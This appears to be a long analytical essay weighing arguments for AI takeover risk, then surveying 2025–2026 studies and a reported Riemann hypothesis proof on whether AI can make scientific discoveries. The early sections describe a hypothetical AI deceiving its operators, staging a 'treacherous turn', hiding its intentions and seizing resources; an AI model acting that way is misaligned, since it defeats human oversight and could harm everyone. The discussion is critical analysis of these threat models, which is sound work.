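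One problem with Bostrom's argument is that a resource can be useful without being worth the risk of seizing it. An AI booking a train ticket would gain almost nothing from a second data centre and would risk a lot by stealing one. Seizing power makes sense only if the goal is large or open-ended enough to justify the risk. A doomer can reply that companies want AI for large, open-ended jobs such as running businesses, and that a single system with a sufficiently ambitious goal could be enough. That is a good reason to worry about some of the AIs that companies will build, but it doesn't show that most possible goals would lead to an attempted takeover.

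### Reasons to stay quiet

A weak AI whose goals conflict with ours has a good reason to cooperate, because people can switch it off. Once it is strong enough to defeat us, that reason disappears. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". If he is right, years of good behaviour by a weak AI may be very poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong.

Yudkowsky made the point more precisely in a 2021 online exchange, which he and Christiano published as a transcript. He imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, since the other 5% would give it away. An AI certain it can hide everything has no such reason to wait, so the behaviour changes abruptly even if the ability to hide improves smoothly. He also expects that when an early AI begins avoiding actions its operators dislike, they will congratulate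 themselves on how good it has become.

The natural objection is that AIs that lie badly should appear before AIs that lie well. They have, and Cotra says the present is extremely far from the world imagined in much of the speculative writing of ten or fifteen years ago, in which superintelligence arrived without warning. An AI may also be unable to wait until it is likely to win. If it expects its makers to replace it in six months with a model that has different goals, it may prefer a 10% chance of winning now to no chance later. Such an attempt would fail nine times out of ten, and people would then get an unmistakable warning.

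Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* takes a middle position. It predicts warning signs, but says they could easily be confusing and ambiguous, and that people would see them while under pressure to build and release powerful systems as fast as possible. This fits the evidence better than the view that disaster would come without warning, but warnings help only if people act on them.

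### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is impossible, but they worry that humanity may not survive its first failure with superintelligence, as Adler explains in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers made aircraft safer by investigating crashes, whereas nobody would be left to investigate such a failure.

People could try to learn from weaker systems first. But they need to know whether an AI will behave well when it is able to take over, and they can't test that directly on an AI that isn't. They can stage a fake opportunity to take over, but a sufficiently capable AI may recognise that it's fake. Still, a moderately capable AI might try to take over and fail, leaving people alive to learn from the attempt. How likely this is depends on how quickly AI goes from easy to impossible to defeat.

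### Yudkowsky against Christiano

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution to take decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky thought it would take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano defended gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and argued about it with Yudkowsky in 2021. Scott Alexander summarised their dispute in the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

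Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3% a year. He predicted that it would double over a complete four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before the first one-year period in which it doubled. He reasoned that somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of an astonishing machine first, and that this version will still be worth a lot of money. But he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

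Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at an ordinary rate until everyone suddenly died. One reason was that he thought regulation would delay AI products, so AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. The other was that he thought a small improvement in design can produce an enormous improvement in ability. As an example, he said that chimps have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but have not built a spaceship that can get 10% of the way to the Moon.

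Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for their ability to do science or invent things, so a simple change could make them much better at both. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find the easy improvements early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it adds one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have set one up sooner.

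Yudkowsky answered that evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. He inferred that some general ability must open up many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across it too. He is right that such an ability exists, but its effect on human history doesn't show how suddenly AI would acquire it. Alexander concluded that the chimp example shouldn't carry much weight.

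The two also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano said that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reaction, in which each neutron produces, on average, *k* neutrons in the next generation. After *n* generations, the original number has been multiplied by *k*ⁿ. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations there are about 45 if *k* is 0.999 and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001.

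The example shows that a tiny improvement can turn a process that dies out into one that explodes, but not how long the explosion takes, which also depends on the length of a generation. Neutrons reproduce in a tiny fraction of a second, while a new AI model needs computers, experiments and a training run.

Their disagreement matters because it determines how people should prepare. If Christiano is right, the danger will become obvious while AI is still weak enough to study, and governments will have time to react. If Yudkowsky is right, most people will still think powerful AI is decades away when it arrives, so any safety method has to be ready beforehand. But gradual change has its own dangers. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* suggests that people may halt a project with an obvious danger point, such as switching on a particle collider, but take many small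 steps without carefully checking the risk of each.

So far, the warnings fit Christiano's picture better. But he no longer thinks they leave much time. In his lectures he said there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within the next six to twelve months. The world economy has never doubled in four years, so if AI soon made it double in one, the takeoff would be fast by his own test. The blogger Zvi (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the dates, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

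### Near certainty and serious risk

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain than most doomers. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky compares the inevitability of this outcome to the laws of physics. He thinks people could still avoid extinction by deciding not to build superintelligence. In September 2026, on the first anniversary of their book, Yudkowsky and his co-authors celebrated "still being alive and fighting".

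To be that certain, they need to be almost sure of every step. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59%. To raise that to 95%, each premise needs about 99%. The step from having the wrong goal to attempting a takeover doesn't look that certain. The Argument's reviewer, who agrees with about half of the book, thinks it proves a fair bit less than it claims. But someone who gives each premise only 70% still ends up with a 17% chance that all five are true, which is enough to worry about.

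Many doomers hold this more moderate view. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and neither ordinary people nor even Donald Trump could stop them, just as one person couldn't stop the US military. He thinks many people might die, but his definition doesn't require extinction. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two other estimates, from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

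| Person | What might happen | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage, such as a major war | One year | Perhaps 20% |
| Christiano | AI takes over, if developers build it as fast and easily as possible | Not stated | About 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government exists, if nothing slows development | One year | About 33% |

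These numbers estimate different things. Shlegeris includes disasters that most people would survive. Christiano's last figure is a one-in-three chance that AI would be able to overthrow the government, not that it will. He also says that he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events to calculate from, and that any number is a subjective opinion. Pinker made much the same complaint about such estimates, but Christiano doesn't think it makes the danger less urgent.

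In *Quickly, There's No Time*, also from November, Zvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks humanity could lose control of its future that year, but considers it unlikely. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, emphasises incentives. In remarks quoted in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he says AI companies have a legal duty to try to maximise profits but no legal duty to avoid wiping out humanity. He thinks even Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, is in a difficult position because it needs money to compete. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, praised their book, though this doesn't necessarily mean he shares its certainty.

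The two groups also want somewhat different things. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global halt, while Christiano wants developers to pause improvements to the most advanced algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. He worries that if a company builds a very powerful AI but delays its release, someone may steal it. They differ over tone as well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public will respond to a blunt message, while more cautious campaigners want to stay on good terms with governments and companies.

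### What the argument needs from discovery

Some of the pessimists' premises would hold even if AI never had an original idea.

| Premise | Does it need AI that makes discoveries? | Does it depend on takeoff speed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can outmatch people | Only for new weapons and other new technology | Not necessarily, but a fast takeoff could give one AI a bigger lead |
| Training misses the intended goals | No | No |
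| Most goals favour gaining resources and surviving | No | No |
| A winning AI need not warn us | No, but it needs to deceive people well | Partly, since a slower takeoff gives people more chances to catch bad liars |
| People may get no second attempt | Not necessarily, though a new weapon would make recovery harder | Largely |

An AI doesn't need new science to cheat on a test, or to work out that it can't finish a job after someone switches it off. Many fast, competent AI hackers could do a lot of damage with known methods. But if AI were bad at discovery, it would be limited to weapons people already understood, so they would have a better chance of defending themselves. It might also improve itself more slowly, which would give people more time to notice failed attempts and learn from them.

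In 2021, Yudkowsky thought, much like the sceptics, that the AI of the time mostly memorised shallow patterns and lacked something deeper that lets humans apply what they know to completely new fields. But he found this alarming, because he thought somebody might find the missing piece and combine it with machines that could already write code, calculate precisely and run on far more computers than their makers had first used.

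## The case that AI is bad at discovery

The experiments of the past year have mostly found that AI agents often come up with reasonable hypotheses, then deal badly with the evidence about them. The usual argument for the discovery obstacle is instead about how models are trained. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Critics argue that both stages pull the model towards what people already think, so it can't come up with anything really new.

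### Better predictions from the same concepts

In the mid-nineteenth century, doctors thought that foul air caused disease. The physician William Farr mapped London's cholera deaths and found that they clustered on low ground, where he supposed the bad air collected. The pattern was real, but it arose because low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have found subtler patterns and made useful predictions, but wouldn't have found the cause, because the records were about air.

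A new theory may not even predict better at first. Physicists once thought light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink just enough to hide its effects, while Einstein dropped the ether. The two theories explained the known data about equally well, so an AI that ranked them by prediction error would have had no reason to choose Einstein's. The advantage of Einstein's theory came later, when it led to new results such as E = mc².

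The essay also describes the Automated Mathematician, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to automate discovery. It combined simple ideas and kept the interesting results. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but many of its discoveries were already implicit in how Lenat had written mathematics into it.

This argument is good when applied to a system that has seen only Farr's tables, but weaker when applied to a language model, which has also read about contaminated water, parasites and many other things that Farr didn't record. According to the same essay, Darwin borrowed ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics. A model that has read widely in every field should be in a good position to do the same, and an agent can collect new data if the old data use the wrong categories.

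The standard is also very high. Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of his day, said the ether was the one thing in physics people could be sure of, and Michelson kept believing in it after his own experiment. An AI that reasoned no better than Kelvin about the ether could still do a lot of useful research. So the argument is a reason to doubt that better prediction alone will produce the deepest discoveries, but not that AI can make ordinary ones.

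### What the training leaves out

Scientists rarely write up failed experiments or describe the skills they picked up in the laboratory, such as recognising a result that looks too clean. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that a model trained on published papers therefore can't learn how and when to abandon a hypothesis. Their main example is the search for solid materials to carry charge in batteries. Several laboratories may have tried a family of materials and dropped it without publishing the failures, so a model trained only on published papers might still recommend it.

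Failed experiments contain useful information. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failures to make certain crystals. The trials their model selected did better than those chosen by experienced chemists. But this result also suggests that the lack of data on failures is not a permanent obstacle, since machine learning worked well once it had that data. Agents that run their own experiments will produce plenty of failures for later agents to learn from, although they will do so much more slowly when working on batteries than on computer programs.

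The second stage of training may cause a different problem. When people rate a model's answers, they tend to prefer familiar ones, so the model learns to stay close to the consensus. Bisht and colleagues tested whether different models propose similar hypotheses. They gave 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology to 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. After reading a paper, each model proposed ten new hypotheses that would extend it. The researchers turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 meant that two lists, treated as vectors, pointed in the same direction.

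On the materials papers, hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for hypotheses from different companies' models. The figures for biology were 0.76 and 0.69. The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained, counting ten copies of one idea as one. For materials, ten hypotheses from a single model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and taking one from each of ten models raised this to only 3.6.

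So asking a second AI adds less than one might hope. But the experiment compared models only with one another, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might also suggest similar extensions. The experiment also doesn't show why the models' suggestions were similar, because the models share much of their training text as well as a tendency to please raters. And a discovery needs only one good idea, so the suggestions don't have to vary. Bisht and colleagues reply that AI should be compared with science as a whole, in which researchers catch each other's errors. That is a fair reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that a model can't produce the one good idea.

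Their argument is about fields in which a test may take months and somebody then has to work out what the result means. They don't claim that AI scientists are impossible, and they leave out mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds and show where it went wrong, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute them.

### Einstein in the lift

In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from experience to a set of basic principles, deduces their consequences, and compares these with experience. Zahavy thinks language models are good at generalising from data and are rapidly getting good at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

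Zahavy uses "the jump" to mean abduction, the kind of inference the baker made about her cold dough. The philosopher Charles Peirce's formula for abduction already contains the hypothesis, so it doesn't explain where the hypothesis came from. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction, therefore separates generating explanations from choosing among them. Zahavy's argument is about generating them.

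His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted every known observation except a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

Einstein made progress by imagining a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent over a small region. He didn't find the right equations until 1915, partly because he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close in 1913 but mistakenly rejected the answer.

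Zahavy accepts that an AI given Einstein's principles could plausibly have derived the equations and might have caught the mistake. But he thinks it couldn't have come up with the lift thought experiment, because Einstein relied on knowing what acceleration and gravity feel like, whereas a language model has only words. He recommends giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act and see what happens. Yann LeCun similarly argued, in a 2022 paper that Zahavy cites, that machines need an internal model of the world. LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

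*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, 2025) gives some experimental support for part of this. It reports that models can behave as if they had learned rules of thumb that work for one task and fail on others, rather than the structure behind the data. But Zahavy's main evidence is one discovery, perhaps the hardest he could have chosen, and nearly every physicist alive in 1907 failed to make it too. Einstein's memories of his own thinking also don't show how other minds must work. Zahavy himself says that an AI could plausibly have noticed that the constant speed of light conflicted with Newton's idea of time, which is a large part of finding the right question.

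*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) offers a counterexample. In July 2026, Farmer showed Claude Fable 5 a diagram of a theory about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting change a gravitational wave leaves behind. He asked the model to search the web for similar-looking images and check whether their sources could improve the theory. It found that part of the diagram resembled maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images that astronomers use to locate dark matter. It then proposed that the two fields used the same mathematics.

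Farmer gives the check in detail. Both theories describe patterns on a sphere, which physicists split into components numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, from a uniform shade to finer and finer detail. Apart from a constant factor of one half, the main operation in each theory multiplies component ℓ by

(ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2).

For ℓ = 2 this is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and for ℓ = 3 it is 120. For ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1 it is zero, so both theories lose the same components. This match would be very unlikely if the two pictures were only superficially similar.

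If recognising the match counts as abduction, a language model without a body has performed abduction at least once. Farmer claims no more than that. He suggested the search strategy himself, the diagram had equations written on it, and nobody has independently repeated the session. He has designed a 30-diagram test but hasn't run it yet.

The model connected two existing pieces of mathematics, which is much less impressive than founding a new theory of gravity. But Einstein's idea in the lift was also that two familiar things were the same, so his jump may have been deeper than the model's but of the same kind. Farmer's case makes it hard to defend the claim that models are "structurally incapable" of such jumps, though one session doesn't show how often a model can make them or how deep its ideas can go.

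### Guessing rules and reading spectra

It is easier to test what a model does after it has a hypothesis. The psychologist Peter Wason invented a game for this in 1960. The experimenter thinks of a rule about groups of three numbers and tells the player that 2, 4, 6 fits it. The player proposes other groups, learns whether each one fits, and says what she thinks the rule is when she feels sure.

Suppose she guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, so she announces her guess, but it is wrong. The rule is just "numbers in increasing order". Her two tests were useless for telling these rules apart, because both rules predicted a yes. She would have done better to try groups that her guess rules out:

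| Group tried | Her guess at the time | What her guess predicts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Even numbers going up by two | Fits | Fits |
| 1, 3, 5 | Even numbers going up by two | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| 1, 2, 10 | Numbers going up in equal steps | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| 10, 2, 1 | Numbers in increasing order | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The second and third answers each force her to drop a guess, and the fourth agrees with a guess that it could have refuted.

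About 20% of Wason's subjects solved the problem. Volunteers later adapted the game for language models, with 60 hidden rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of late 2024, scored well below 70%, even though its instructions told it to consider several hypotheses and look for tests that could disprove them. The volunteers didn't test people on the same 60 rules, and Wason's 20% isn't a fair comparison because he used only one rule and deliberately gave his subjects a misleading first example. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the models of 2026, so the result is little evidence of whether the weakness has lasted.

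The Scientific Discovery Evaluation, from December 2025, is closer to real research. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials and physics chose projects that interested them and divided these into 43 research scenarios, with 1,125 questions in all. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.85 out of 1 on planning how to make a molecule, but only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measurements.

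This gap is roughly what a sceptic would predict. Chemists have published many recipes for making molecules, but to interpret an NMR result, a model has to propose a structure that would explain it. Larger models and longer reasoning also brought diminishing gains, and the best models from different companies had the same weaknesses. That suggests a problem with their shared methods rather than with one model.

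However, models in the evaluation also worked on whole projects, and they sometimes did well on these despite scoring badly on the related questions. A low score on a single step therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model can help make a discovery. Without scores from chemists on the same questions, it is also hard to know how bad 0.23 is. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and no rerun on a newer model has surfaced.

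### Agents that ignore their own results

A YouTuber called FatherPhi asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. It said the free end would swing down. He then let go of one end on live video but kept the pen level with his other hand, and ChatGPT said it had seen the pen rotate as expected. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* retells the story to introduce a much more careful study.

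That study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. In one task, the agent had to work out how a hidden network of resistors was connected by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. In another, it had to identify the metals in a solution by adding chemicals and watching what happened. The models were GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download.

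The researchers then examined the steps that the agents took. Science News reports that this part covered 619 tasks.

| What the agent did | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ignored a result it had gathered | 68% |
| Made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Changed its mind because the evidence refuted a belief | 26% |
| Brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

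These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers report no results from human scientists for comparison. An agent also counted as ignoring evidence if it did so even once in a long task. The agents ignored evidence more often on the routine tasks they were good at (82%) than on the tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses (60%), so ignoring a result must often have been harmless. Another possible problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the steps, including its own, although it agreed closely with people on the 25 cases used as a check.

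The results don't fit Zahavy's account very well. In 65% of the tasks, the agents formed hypotheses from the evidence they had. They usually failed to test those hypotheses properly and change them.

Ríos-García and colleagues think the fault is in the models themselves. Agents run inside a *scaffold*, software that gives a model its instructions and tools and passes the results back. The choice between the two scaffolds they tried accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that they could explain, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. Better models knew more and made fewer mistakes, but their reasoning followed much the same pattern. The researchers conclude that developers will have to train models to reason scientifically. That is a serious problem for today's models but not a limit on what training can achieve. Two of the researchers, Kevin Jablonka and N.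 M. Anoop Krishnan, also worked on Bisht and colleagues' paper, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

Other experiments suggest that some scaffolds do help. An ordinary planning agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. When a procedure required it to record each hypothesis and link every change of belief to a piece of evidence, it revised its beliefs in both directions. Some of that change is to be expected, because a procedure that requires agents to record updates will produce more recorded updates. But the agents in *EvoSCM* (2026) also kept an explicit, revisable model of causes and effects, and in three areas they gave more accurate explanations and predictions than ordinary agents. Neither of the scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues used worked like this.

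Newer models have this weakness too. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) tests agents that use newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5, on problems whose expected answer depends on the data. The researchers alter the data in two ways and check whether the agents' answers change.

When the researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the data weren't enough to answer the question. In 84% of those runs, they gave the expected answer anyway. So the agents both said the data weren't enough and withheld the expected answer in only about 6% of all runs without the evidence (0.35 × 0.16). When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

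In most of the runs where an agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict, so the agents don't seem to have been deliberately distrusting the data, as a scientist sensibly might when data contradict well-established biology. This habit would do the most harm in discovery, where the accepted answer may be wrong. The way developers reward models may be part of the cause, since an ordinary benchmark gives full marks for the expected answer however the agent reached it. In this experiment, the agents still got 77% of the credit after the evidence was gone. Developers could change that by rewarding an agent for saying that it doesn't know.

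### Six days on an unpublished question

A more realistic test is to give an agent a research question and have experts judge its paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personalities language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model.

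The researchers gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, along with $3,000 of access to the model, powerful computers for its experiments, and the web. An author of each original paper helped grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one of the agent's papers scored 2 ("reject") and the other scored 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, needing human help only with logistics and one software bug. Most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' starting hypotheses were also similar to those the original authors had tried first, so the agents had sensible ideas here too.

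The agents gave up on those ideas too soon. The agent working on personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

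The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These systems raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the research. They were honest to a fault and kept replacing exciting claims with weak negative ones, but they rarely asked whether their experiments had been good enough to justify giving up.

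Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan have argued publicly that AI will change the world slowly, a view this result supports. Conference reviewing is inconsistent too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. But scores of 1 and 2 are well below the bar for acceptance, and the researchers have released the reviews for others to check.

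Nobody gave a person the same question and six days, so we have no direct human baseline. The original research took months. More time probably wouldn't have helped the agents much, given how quickly they stopped exploring.

The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and found nearly all the same failures. This makes it unlikely that the problem was specific to Claude or its software, but both models date from about the same time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try Opus 5 and Fable 5, which will better test whether newer models have the same problem.

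### What is left of the obstacle

The agents in both sets of experiments misjudged how much a result should count, but in opposite directions. Ríos-García and colleagues found agents that kept their beliefs whatever the results, while the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests dropped promising ideas after one or two weak experiments. The baker would make the same mistake if she heated her kitchen for ten minutes, got another flat loaf and ruled out temperature for good, or if she heated it all night and ignored the result.

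The tests support at least a narrow version of the discovery obstacle, in which open-ended work without quick feedback on errors often leads the AI agents of 2026 to misjudge how much a result should change their conclusions. Careful human direction or a scaffold that tracks their beliefs may make up for this. The claim doesn't apply to work where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming.

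This is much weaker than saying that AI can't form new hypotheses. The agents formed plenty, though none of the tests required an idea as original as general relativity, so they can't rule out an obstacle that appears only at that level of originality. The tests also give little indication of how long the weakness will last. The most direct evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 organised its reasoning much as GPT-4o did, though GPT-4o was over a year older. To find out whether that is still true, somebody would have to give the same test to newer models.

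## What AI has discovered since 2025

In early 2025, the researcher Cole Wyeth argued that language models had never produced an important new insight. Others asked online for counterexamples, and the discussion split into two questions. The first was whether a model had ever had such an insight, which a single example would settle. The second was whether models could produce and recognise insights about as reliably as human scientists. One participant argued that occasional success wouldn't show reliability, since even a stopped clock is right twice a day.

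Another wondered why models weren't solving open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Someone suggested that models might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis, but called this very speculative. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the hypothesis with Claude's help.

### Why credit is hard to assign

RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) reported no example of a language model making a new conceptual discovery. Such a discovery would be an idea that people could grasp and build on, like August Kekulé's realisation that the benzene molecule is a ring. The commentary didn't count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, because it solved a well-understood computational problem using a lot of data.

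The commentary predicted years of argument about whether AI had met this standard. Anyone can produce a correct new result by combining a few known facts in a way nobody has bothered to try, but important results are hard to produce, and researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. Scientists also exchange ideas with a model as they work, so it may be impossible to say afterwards who came up with what. RAND correctly expected that AI would make discoveries most easily in pure mathematics, because computers can verify proofs.

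But a computer that can check whether a proof is correct can't necessarily determine whether it is original. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) tested 19 ways of measuring how different two proofs are and got conflicting results. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together the primes on any finite list, adding one, and taking the smallest prime factor of the result, which can't be on the list. For the list 2, 3, 5, this gives 31. Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof uses topology and looks completely different, but when Nikolaou ran it on finite lists of primes, it produced the same new primes as Euclid's. So whether an AI's proof is new may depend on whether people compare how it is written or what it does.

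### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of *s* for which the sum has no finite value. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these have real part 1/2, so that they lie on a vertical line in the complex plane.

The zeros determine how far the primes differ from their average pattern. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula gives about 78,627, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. That is an error of 129. If Riemann was right, the error for primes below *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million. A zero off the line would cause much larger errors at larger values of *x*.

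In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites two follow-ups by other mathematicians, a new proof of the two-thirds bound from September and a slight improvement from October.

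Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the full proof, worked on it with an internal version of Claude from October 6 to November 16, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but has a zero of order at least *m* at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with their orders, so there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions. If *D* is 1,000 and *m* is 50, there are at most 20.

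Stepanov took derivatives to check the order of a zero, but whole numbers have no ordinary derivative. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested a length of √*X*, where *X* is a quantity in the argument. MeteoWeb credits Claude with the chain itself, but the two reports that describe Alpöge's note more closely credit Claude only with the length.

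Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. As a simple illustration, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ can't lie strictly between zero and a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The argument gets its estimates from this conflict between divisibility and size, and it connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions.

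Claude's part was much larger than choosing one length. Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. But he also steered it, and had long been preparing. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he said on television that proving the hypothesis was his dream. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he hasn't disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used, so nobody outside can say exactly who did what. His account is the only one, and though it may well be accurate, his employer, which went public the day before he published the proof, benefits if people give Claude a lot of the credit.

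### Checking seventeen million lines

People don't need to trust Alpöge or Anthropic that the proof is correct, because Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from what has already been proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel has had bugs, but that people have written versions of it in several programming languages, and these versions are unlikely to share a bug.

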